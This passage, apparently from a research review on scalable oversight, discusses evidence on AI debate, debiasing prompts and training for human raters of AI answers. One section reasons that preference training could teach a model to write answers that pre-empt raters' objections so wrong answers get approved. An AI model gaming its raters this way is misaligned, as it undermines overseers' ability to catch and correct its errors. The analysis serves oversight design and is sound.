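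*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results on debate as mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges when the text was hidden from the judges. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since current models argue much better.

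Newer experiments test whether a debate can overcome what people already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Among those who generally accepted the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with a single AI adviser. The fall was steepest, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the adviser disagreed with the person's first answer. Having an opponent argue against the AI seems to have helped protect people who already leaned towards the truth from being persuaded out of it.

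Carro and colleagues went further by recruiting about half their judges from people with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The study had 507 participants, and Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, wrote the debates. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a significant increase, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

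This is some of the best evidence that hearing both sides can correct people, but the effect is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% that people would get by guessing, so just over half of the gain would have appeared even if the debate had only made everyone unsure enough to guess. The percentages also imply that the two groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance.

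Combining judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had seen a debate and let them vote, with more confident votes weighted more heavily, accuracy reached 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. This is another reason for a company with several raters to collect independent judgments.

Debate doesn't remove bias from judging. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how one side argued moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, although the evidence stayed the same.

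### How close these tests come to considering the opposite

None of these experiments made raters write reasons against the verdict they currently held.

| Experiment | What people received | How it differed from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | One argument for each answer | The model wrote the reasons, including reasons for the answer people already favoured |
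| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Six questions to research | People looked up facts but didn't have to argue against the AI or themselves |
| Jain and colleagues | Two opposing fact-checks | The AI wrote both, and people could skip them |
| Xu and colleagues | Two possible answers with explanations | The AI chose the alternative, and people tended to discount it |
| Carro and colleagues | A debate of several rounds | The AIs replied to each other's objections, and people saw no overall AI verdict |

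The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closest, because people read the arguments after making a first guess. It resembles the version of Lord and colleagues' experiment in which materials made the opposite possibility easier to notice. But reading one argument for each side also resembles writing one reason for and one against, which didn't significantly improve calibration in Koriat and colleagues' experiment.

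Writing an objection takes at least some thought, whereas people can skim an AI's argument without thinking, as they may have done with the opposing fact-checks. So a prompt that asks raters for an objection may not do worse than these displays, even though it adds no facts. The disappointing results are a reason to doubt that opposing arguments from an AI will fix oversight, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if raters had to state an objection and then check it.

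The experiments also differ in what people knew about the AI's own opinion. In most debate experiments, researchers assign the positions, so a single adviser is wrong half the time. Judges have no good reason to defer to such an adviser, and it is much easier to beat than an AI that chose its own answer. Real raters usually know which answer the AI prefers and that the AI is normally right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than consulting a modern AI that chose its own answer.

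### Missing knowledge or bias

How much a debiasing prompt could help depends on whether raters fail because they don't know enough or because they make poor use of what they know or can find.

Much of the evidence suggests that raters make mistakes because they lack knowledge. Recchia and colleagues' first group of raters did barely better than chance before they talked to the model. Jain and colleagues' raters improved when they received relevant quotations, and Xu and colleagues' raters improved when they received correct answers. Bonuses for accuracy did little, as one would expect if raters were already trying hard but didn't know the answer.

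But missing knowledge can't explain why people did worse with more information. In Jain and colleagues' study, one group of raters saw search results and quotations, and another saw the same kinds of material plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts. When the AI was wrong, 64% of the first group's ratings were correct, compared with about 45% of the second's, even though the second group had everything it needed to do as well as the first. Similarly, people in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw the correct second answer and still tended to discount it.

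Some of this deference is sensible for people who can't judge an answer themselves. When the AI was right, Jain and colleagues' raters also agreed with it more often if they could see its verdict, which made up for much of the harm. Calling the whole effect a bias would be an overstatement. Their mistake was giving the AI's verdict as much weight on difficult sentences, where unaided people did better, as it would have deserved on easy ones.

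Those figures give a rough estimate of how much a prompt could help on such items. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts were wrong about 55% of the time, while raters who saw only the search results and quotations were wrong 36% of the time. Removing the AI's conclusions therefore removed roughly a third of the mistakes. A prompt that completely cancelled the influence of those conclusions, but led raters to no new facts, would have about the same effect. The other mistakes would remain, because people also made them without a verdict to follow. Where the rater's job allows it, hiding the verdict would achieve the same thing without a prompt.

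When raters have to see the AI's answer, asking them what fact would make it wrong might help in a way that hiding the answer can't. The freelancers had 20 minutes, internet access and a reason to be careful, but many of them stopped once they had found no evidence against the AI. The question addresses that mistake directly, though it could fail if raters don't know enough to answer it.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both the prompt and the information. In the van example, half the raters could get a textbook page with the rule about posted withdrawals, and the other half could get a page of similar length without it. Some raters in each group would have to write an objection, and all the raters would also check correct answers. If raters who had the rule still accepted the wrong answer unless the prompt made them use it, the problem would be bias. If the page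 alone fixed most of the errors and the prompt did nothing without it, the problem would be missing knowledge, and the company would do better to spend its money on the textbook than on the prompt.

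## New errors that a prompt can introduce

A rater who doesn't know enough to use a debiasing prompt well may still change a verdict because of it, and the new verdict can be wrong. A prompt can also cause errors without affecting how raters reason, by making one verdict more work than the other. If raters can approve an AI's answer with one click but have to write two sentences to reject it, an unsure rater has a reason to approve it regardless of whether it is right.

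### When one verdict takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe in their safety report, measured the effect of extra work on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim, supposedly from an AI, about one of the figures, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and people had to decide whether the claim was correct. The researchers had written the claims themselves and copied the kinds of mistake that language models make on this task.

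They varied three things, which gave eight groups:

- *Work.* Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they called a claim wrong. The others only had to call it wrong.
- *First impressions.* The first three claims were either all right or all wrong.
- *Pay.* Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored everyone on the remaining seven claims, four of which were wrong.

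People who had to enter the right figure accepted more of the wrong claims, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more willing to accept claims without making them less accurate. It may even have helped some of them, because someone who doubts a correct figure and has to look for a better one in the table won't find it, and may then realise that the AI was right. This is a guess, but it would explain why people rejected fewer right claims.

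Neither the bonus nor the first three claims made a meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, or that the bonus was too small and too hard to win. People caught 82% of the claims with a misspelt figure but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions count. This supports the first explanation, because a bonus doesn't help people understand a rule.

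Attitudes to AI mattered more. Fewer than half of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Among those who had, people with less favourable views accepted fewer wrong claims, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall. Most of the scored claims were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject, so this result doesn't by itself show that companies should hire sceptics. Someone who rejected an extra ten percentage points of both right and wrong claims would be about 1.4 points more accurate on this test, but 9 points less accurate with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

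Writing a justification takes longer than entering a figure from a table, so it could have a larger effect. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each table after the first three. Suppose a company pays raters 15p per item for similar work and requires a one-minute justification for every rejection. Raters then earn £11.25 an hour while approving answers and £5 an hour while rejecting them. If they respond as people did in the experiment, they will approve more of both the right and the wrong answers. A consider-the-opposite prompt that appears only when someone is about to approve would make raters reject more of both, because rejecting the answer avoids the prompt. On a preference scale, a company that asks for explanations only of strong preferences would probably collect many weak ones. These are all inferences, because the experiment required corrections rather than reasons.

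Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the claims and another correct those the first group calls wrong. A company can apply the same principle to a prompt by asking raters for the same thing after either verdict, such as the deciding fact and where they checked it. Asking only for a reason would still favour approval, because raters can justify approving by repeating the AI's own reasons. The company can also compare how long the two verdicts take, since a prompt that adds a minute to rejections and ten seconds to approvals still makes rejecting more work.

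### Suspicion that spreads to right answers

Raters who are repeatedly asked why an answer might be wrong could reasonably conclude that many answers are wrong. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) found a similar side effect in measures against false news. In the study, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation, except for a control group that saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false claims and three true ones on a four-point scale. The table shows how much each measure lowered Americans' ratings compared with the control group's.

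| Measure | Fall in belief in false claims | Fall in belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | 0.37 | not significant |
| Tips for spotting fake news | 0.14 | not significant |
| Tips for spotting biased news | not significant | 0.10 |
| Coverage of misinformation, with context | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Coverage of misinformation, without context | 0.14 | 0.13 |

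In Poland, four of the six measures lowered belief in true claims, while only the two fact-checks lowered belief in false ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong were significant. If points on the belief scale behave like acceptance rates, the break-even rule implies that coverage with context would improve Americans' judgment only if about a third or more of the claims they saw were false. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation.

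Of these measures, the tips for spotting fake news are the closest to a debiasing prompt. They did not significantly lower belief in true claims in the United States or Poland, but they didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones either. When a measure does improve that ability, it can increase suspicion even more. Seabrooke and colleagues list results from about 14,000 players of the Bad News game, whose ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 0.17 standard deviations while their tendency to call headlines false grew by 0.40.

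Telling people to be sceptical of AI advice may also make their judgments worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with the help of simulated AI advice that became less accurate during part of the experiment. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to a summary by TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, this instruction did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, even though the less accurate advice warranted more suspicion.

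Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. These students rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% in the control group, a significant difference. They accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the control group, but this difference was not significant. The gap between how often students accepted correct and wrong solutions was therefore about 14 percentage points among those who read the text, compared with 25 in the control group. These figures are imprecise because there were so few students, and the text was a short lesson rather than a prompt. *Teaching Students to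 Question the Machine* (2026) reports that another AI literacy lesson did improve how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

People can also distrust AI-written text in general and still be influenced by a particular error in it. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had people read a deliberately one-sided ChatGPT article claiming that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. A passage explaining why AI-written text can mislead lowered people's trust in such text, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. In a second experiment, correcting the article's content reduced its influence, but only the passage and correction together eliminated it, so the general warning may have helped once people also knew what was wrong.

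Some warnings have worked better. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, about half of it wrong. When the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad on difficult questions from the American law school admission test. The same reminder did not improve their use of advice on how many beans were in a jar. Highlighting the words the model was least sure of, or leaving people to work out the final answer themselves, mostly reduced reliance on good and bad advice alike. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, and none of these measures significantly changed how accurate people's final answers were.

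*Warning people about the risk of AI error* gives a clearer example of a warning that helped. In one experiment, people judged whether samples contained more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for samples with 60% dark cells. People who knew about the risk of error misjudged 32% of those samples in the first phase and 15% in the second, compared with 35% and 24% for people who didn't. On the mirror-image samples, with 40% dark cells, the informed group's error rate was only slightly higher (8% against 6%), so general suspicion of the AI doesn't seem to explain most of the benefit.

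The best-supported remedy is to tell people where an AI tends to fail. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider targeted information more promising, and cite a study in which descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people in three kinds of task. For the question about the van, a targeted prompt could read, "This model often confuses the date a letter is posted with the date it takes effect." A company can write such a prompt only if it knows the model's weaknesses. If it doesn't, it can at least tell raters roughly what share of the answers are wrong, so they don't have to guess from the prompt's wording.

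### When strictness looks like competence

People may also be better at correcting an AI's errors in one direction than in the other. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out that the exercise deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that a colleague or an AI had given the mark, then asked for the teacher's own.

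| | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's mark | Average distance from the fair mark, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label widened the gap between their mark and the fair one by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. Teachers still ended up further from the fair mark when the error was lenient, regardless of who they thought had made it.

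Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader seem competent, but their evidence is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own marks, so they may have chosen the ratings partly to justify those marks. The paper also attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able than a colleague, but reports elsewhere that teachers rated the colleague as more able in both versions.

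The experiment didn't test a debiasing prompt, but it suggests how one could go wrong. A teacher who is told to be sceptical of the AI still doesn't know whether a mark is too high or too low. A question such as "Could this mark be too generous?" suggests a direction, which is the wrong one if the mark is too harsh. Raters may face the same problem when they check one AI's criticism of another AI's answer. If the criticism is mistaken, asking them why the answer might be wrong pushes them towards the mistake. It would be safer to ask what would justify a higher mark and what would justify a lower one. A test of the prompt should include errors in both directions and report the results separately, because better judgement of lenient marks could otherwise hide worse judgement of harsh ones.

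### When every rater sees the same prompt

Raters often make different mistakes, but a company usually gives them all the same prompt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that shared working conditions can bias labels even when raters judge independently, and a badly worded prompt is one such condition.

Suppose five raters independently compare two responses, and each has a 55% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will choose it 59% of the time. If a prompt lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only 41% of the time. More raters help in the first case and do harm in the second:

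| Number of raters | Majority correct, each right 55% of the time | Majority correct, each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 25 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |

Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because two of these raters agree on 50.5% of comparisons whether each is right 55% or 45% of the time.

Without the prompt, a reward model trained on the individual labels would learn to score the better response about 0.20 higher than the worse one, since log(0.55/0.45) is 0.20. With the prompt, it would score the better response about 0.20 lower. Training on majority verdicts from five raters would widen the gap to 0.38 in either direction, so with the prompt, voting would increase the reward model's error.

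A prompt can introduce new errors without lowering raters' overall accuracy. For example, raters might always compare a detailed response with a vague one, where each kind is better half the time, and choose the better response 55% of the time whichever kind it is. If a prompt then asks what might be wrong with each response, raters might become ten percentage points more likely to choose the vague one, because detailed responses contain more claims to doubt. Their accuracy would fall to 45% when the detailed response is better and rise to 65% when the vague one is better, so it would still be 55% overall.

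| | Correct choices without the prompt | Correct choices with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vague response is better | 55% | 65% |
| Detailed response is better | 55% | 45% |
| All comparisons | 55% | 55% |

Raters now choose the vague response more often than not, even when the detailed one is better. The prompt would still look harmless in a test that reported only overall accuracy. The reward model would learn to score vague responses higher whether or not they are better, and a language model trained on those scores would learn to be vague.

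A company can find such a problem by randomly choosing which raters see the prompt on each comparison. If the prompted raters choose vague, short or cautious responses more often, the company can use pairs with known answers to check whether this shift made them more accurate. Mixing prompted and unprompted raters also reduces the harm. In the example with five raters, if only two of them saw the harmful prompt, the majority would still be right 52% of the time. Giving raters different wordings could also help, provided the wordings don't all bias raters in the same direction.

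### Filling in the box

A rater can also satisfy a prompt without thinking about the answer they are judging. Someone who has to write a reason why each answer might be wrong can type "The AI may have overlooked an exception" every time. If they then approve the answer, the company's records will make it look as if they considered how it might be wrong, and a manager may trust the verdict more than one with no reason attached.

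Tiredness probably makes this more common. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. The later tables were different, and people get quicker with practice, so the drop doesn't prove that they became careless. Beck and colleagues warn that ten tables may have been too few to show the effects of fatigue, and that correcting errors might feel more burdensome as a task goes on. Bo and colleagues raise a related concern, that people can learn to ignore a reminder to verify advice if it is usually unnecessary, an effect called alarm fatigue. They suggest varying the reminder or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

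If a prompt appears only on doubtful items, raters may start to treat it as a hint that the answer is wrong, and its absence as a sign that the answer is safe. Choosing the items at random would keep the workload down without revealing which answers are doubtful, although it would waste some prompts on easy answers.

Raters can also get a chatbot to write their reasons. This is worse than a stock phrase because the result looks specific and careful. If the chatbot is the model being checked, or one with similar training, its reason may repeat the original mistake. In the van example, it could write a confident paragraph defending the AI's answer on the mistaken basis that a withdrawal takes effect on posting. The accountability prompt was meant to make raters think for themselves, but a reviewer might not realise that they were reading a second AI opinion under the rater's name and that nobody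 had checked the rule.

Longer compulsory answers would make both problems worse, since they give raters more reason to copy text. It seems better to ask for something short that depends on the item, such as the sentence in the AI's answer that would have to be false for the verdict to change. Raters could select that sentence on the screen instead of writing about it. A company could check written reasons by shuffling a sample and asking another person to match each one to its item. Stock phrases would fail this test, but AI-written reasons would usually pass, so a reviewer would also have to ask a few raters to explain their reasons in conversation. These suggestions are based on how people could get round a prompt and would need testing.

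### Answers that satisfy the prompt in advance

If a company trains a model on judgments that overseers made using a debiasing prompt, the model may learn to write answers that make the prompt easy to satisfy. This is an inference from how preference training works, not a finding about an existing model.

Suppose raters must give a reason an answer might be wrong before they approve it. The AI's wrong answer about the van could include the sentence, "You might think that the buyer's acceptance created a contract, but the seller had already withdrawn the offer." The rater could then copy that objection and accept the reply that seems to settle it. Without that sentence, the rater would have to find an objection alone and might find a better one. If raters approve answers with such sentences more often, the reward model will score those answers higher and the language model will learn to include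 them, whether or not the answers are right.

The same could happen with the other prompts. Raters who expect to justify their verdicts might prefer answers that include a line they can quote to a reviewer. Raters who must answer a "what if" question might prefer answers that already discuss a changed case, and the model could learn to choose a case that doesn't expose its mistake. Hiding the wording of the prompt from the model wouldn't prevent this, because the model would learn from the raters' choices.

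Training could amplify a small effect on raters. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation, a three-point shift in raters' preferences more than tripled the odds of the favoured response after training. Good answers often discuss objections, so a company shouldn't simply penalise answers that do. It could instead test the prompt by taking answers it knows to be wrong, adding to half of them a paragraph that raises and dismisses an objection, and giving both kinds to raters who see the prompt and raters who don't. If the paragraph raises approval of wrong answers more among the prompted raters, training on their judgments would teach the model to add such paragraphs to wrong answers.

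## Whether debiasing lasts and carries over to new tasks

A debiasing prompt can help raters, or lead a language model to learn to write answers that suit the prompt, only if it keeps influencing raters throughout a project. But experiments on these prompts often take less than an hour.

Researchers can ask three things about how durable an effect is:

- *Retention:* does it last after the intervention ends? Raters who had to write objections in March may or may not still look for them in May, when nobody asks.
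- *Habituation:* does it fade while the prompt is still in use? The five-hundredth request for an objection may get less thought than the fifth.
- *Transfer:* does it carry over to another bias, task or subject? A prompt that helps with contract law may do nothing for medicine.

A training course depends on retention, because people have to remember it while they work. A prompt that appears with every item reminds them each time, so retention matters much less and habituation matters more. Most long-term studies test training, so they measure retention. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes a pessimistic view, which it traces to Daniel Kahneman, that training may teach people to correct a bias when something reminds them of it but won't help them in ordinary life, where nothing does. Even if that were right, prompts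 could still work, because they provide the reminder.

### The average effect of training

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. In the 41 studies that measured how often people committed a bias, training reduced the biases it targeted by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

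An effect of 0.26 is small. With an effect this size, if half of untrained students made a particular error, about 40% of trained students would make it. The true effect may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. They also found some signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. They leave open whether the training improves decisions outside the classroom.

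The effects also varied by bias. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the review by members of its team, reports that confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge", while overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind*, Swaryandini suggests that this is because people tend to remember the times they were right and rarely hear how often they were wrong.

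This pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants raters to catch more errors, since confirmation bias affects which errors they look for. Training might improve raters' calibration more than their ability to catch errors. A company could score raters on items with known answers and show them how often they are right when they feel 90% sure.

### One game, eight weeks later

Some individual studies found much larger effects. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave people a single training session on three biases, including confirmation bias. Some watched a 30-minute video that explained the biases and suggested ways to avoid them. Others played a detective game for about an hour. The game prompted biased decisions, then showed players how biased they had been and gave them practice problems with immediate feedback.

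In the first of two experiments, 243 people took a bias test before and after the session, and 196 took another test online eight weeks later. The table shows the reduction in bias from the first test, in standard deviations.

| | Straight after training | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, all three biases | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| Game, confirmation bias only | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Video, all three biases | 0.69 | 0.66 |
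| Video, confirmation bias only | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The game's effect on confirmation bias fell by about half in eight weeks but was still more than half a standard deviation. A contract for preference data might last six weeks, so that much retention would be good enough for many rating projects.

These figures aren't comparable with the average of 0.26, because they compare people with their own earlier scores and not with an untrained group. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes another experiment in which people who had watched an unrelated video became less biased over the next eight weeks, though they improved less than people who had played the games. Practice also can't explain why the game worked better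 than the video, because both groups took the same tests.

People who watched the video learned more about the biases than people who played the game, but their own bias fell less. On a test of recognising biases, scored from 0 to 100, the video group rose from 35 to 69 immediately after training, and the game group from 36 to 59. Recognising a bias therefore seems to matter less than practice in avoiding it. This is another reason to doubt that general warnings work, and perhaps also prompts that name a bias without telling raters what to do about it.

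Morewedge and colleagues also found some transfer. Their test used six kinds of question about confirmation bias, and the game taught only three. Eight weeks later, people who had played it were still less biased on both the kinds it taught (by 0.24 standard deviations) and the kinds it didn't (by 0.65). Training is unlikely to work better on untaught questions, and the difference between the two was not significant after an adjustment for first-test scores. However, people knew they were taking a test of judgment, which may have reminded them of the training.

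### An unannounced test of the same game

Sellier and colleagues removed that reminder. They offered the detective game to business students in Paris, who later worked on a case in one of their ordinary classes. Nobody told them the two were connected. Each student played the head of a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw at a guaranteed cost.

The case is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One chart shows the temperatures at which engines failed, with no clear pattern. Another shows the temperatures at races without failures. Students have to compare the two charts to see that the engine will almost certainly fail, so a student who expects to race and stops at the first chart will miss the danger.

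Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. This is a relative reduction of 19%, the figure in the abstract on the Association for Psychological Science's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The paper instead reports that trained students were 29% less likely to make the worse choice, and PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* repeats that figure.

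Students in the study by Sellier and colleagues chose their own training dates instead of being randomly assigned to groups. The untrained group consisted of students who chose dates after the case and 22 who signed up but never came. More thoughtful students may have chosen earlier dates. Trained students did score slightly higher on a short test of whether people question their first intuition, although the game itself could have caused that. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case, who should have been more alike. Of these, half of those trained before the case chose to race, compared with 86% of those trained after it.

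The evidence on retention is weaker. Students who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier chose to race 63.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 56.8% among those who had trained more recently. But the earlier group had only 57 students, and its result wasn't clearly different from the untrained students' either. The gap between the earlier group and the untrained students was nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15.

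A harder problem is that withdrawing was the right answer for everyone, so a student whom the game had simply made more cautious would also have done better. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident, but that confidence didn't explain their choices. This doesn't rule out caution, because a person can be more cautious about racing without being less confident in the decision to withdraw. A second case in which racing was the better choice would have shown whether training made students better at judging when to race or only less willing to race.

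In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). A consider-the-opposite prompt is meant to increase the number of contrary arguments, so even if the game had the effect Sellier and colleagues believe it had, it may have worked differently from the prompt. The students may also have thought of these reasons only after deciding.

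### How little evidence there is

Korteling and colleagues looked for every study that measured the effect of a debiasing intervention at least two weeks after training, or tested it on realistic behaviour outside the training. They found 12 that met their standards, and 11 of those tested games or videos. Most of the games still had an effect at the last measurement, which was never more than 12 weeks after training. Only the study on the racing case tested realistic transfer. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such interventions substantially improve decisions in real life, and they call for studies lasting at least a year.

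They are also sceptical of the racing result. They suspect that students had learned a "trick" of looking for evidence against any hypothesis they had to test, without losing the broader habit of favouring their own beliefs. They call the effect small because they misread the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer. It is the relative fall in the number of bad decisions, or about 13 fewer per hundred students, and nobody can tell which students the training changed.

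The point about the trick matters less for raters than for people in general, because a company doesn't need its raters to become more rational outside work. A trick that reliably made them look up the rule on posted withdrawals would be enough, as long as it didn't also make them reject too many right answers.

In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, Swaryandini's colleagues report that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time. However, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) had only limited success with training that covered ten biases. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, they taught people to recognise the same bias in different situations by drawing analogies between them. They tested 154 people before the training and again four weeks later. According to Korteling and colleagues, the training improved a combined score for four statistical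 biases but had no significant lasting effect on any single bias.

### A semester of practice

The longest-lasting effects come from a much longer course. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 113 students in a critical thinking class and 284 in other philosophy classes at the same university. The class taught rules against five errors, with rhymes such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls". Students first agreed to each rule in an easy case, such as one where someone blames acne on a single chocolate bar. They spent the rest of the semester practising on cases where the rule was harder to recognise, with cases for different rules mixed together.

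Sixteen months after the class, 28 of its students and 66 of the others answered new questions. They rated how strong a reason each argument's facts gave for its conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). Four of the arguments contained errors that the class had reduced, and two were reasonably sound. The fifth rule concerned the gambler's fallacy, which few students had committed in the first place.

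| Argument | Trained students, before and 16 months after | Other students, before and 16 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Infers a cause from a correlation | 4.54 and 3.39 | 4.32 and 4.98 |
| Ignores that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 4.75 and 3.18 | 4.75 and 4.25 |
| Counts money or effort already spent as a reason to continue | 4.79 and 1.86 | 5.59 and 4.17 |
| Ignores a better alternative | 5.50 and 2.32 | 5.29 and 4.95 |
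| Sound arguments, average of two | 5.02 and 4.63 | 5.18 and 5.22 |

This study is unusually useful because it included two sound arguments, which show whether students had become suspicious of everything. Compared with the changes among other students, trained students' ratings fell by about 1.8 points for flawed arguments and 0.4 for sound ones. If acceptance rates fell in proportion to these drops, the class would improve overall accuracy wherever more than about a fifth of arguments were flawed. That is a better tradeoff than many debiasing measures offer, but the class would still reduce overall accuracy for an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time.

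These results call for caution because students chose their own classes and only about a quarter of each group answered the last survey. That survey had one question for each error, in the same format as before, and one of the researchers had taught the class. A survey from a former teacher could easily remind students of that teacher's rules. The effects are probably too large to be due to chance, but they may not carry over to an argument that someone encounters during ordinary work.

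The course was also expensive, as Bishop and colleagues acknowledge. A company might give a semester of training to a small team that checks an AI's most consequential answers, but it is unlikely to do the same for thousands of online workers.

### Professionals and students

Most of this research used students, and people who judge evidence for a living might respond differently. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained people who estimate the risks of floods, wars and other disasters for a European government. The sample included more than half of the country's national risk analysts, along with students on related master's courses. The training was about 40 minutes long, with a short lecture and the racing case, which the group worked through together.

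Complete data came from 56 analysts and 116 students. Before the training, the analysts already showed less confirmation bias than the students, both on questions about national risks and on general questions. Both groups improved by similar amounts after the training, so even experienced analysts had some bias that training could reduce.

However, the second test came straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether any effect lasts. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out a practice effect. The test used logic puzzles and questions about how to test a possible cause, not the analysts' actual forecasts. Training that reduces bias on puzzles about floods may not make flood forecasts more accurate.

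Analysts and students both considered themselves less biased than the average person, but these opinions were unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed. A company therefore couldn't find out which raters need a debiasing prompt by asking them how biased they are.

### Teaching doctors to stop and think

Medical researchers have tested debiasing on diagnosis, a task much closer to rating AI answers, since a diagnosis is right or wrong and a doctor may see hundreds of patients. They often use "cognitive forcing" to mean a strategy that doctors learn and must remember to apply, rather than a design that makes them pause.

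*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested a 90-minute seminar that taught final-year medical students two such strategies. One was meant to stop students from ending their search after finding a first diagnosis, and the other to stop them from settling on a common disease when the patient had a rare one. More than three weeks later, 145 trained students and 46 untrained ones diagnosed six test cases in an exam.

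| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the rare disease | 45% | 45% |

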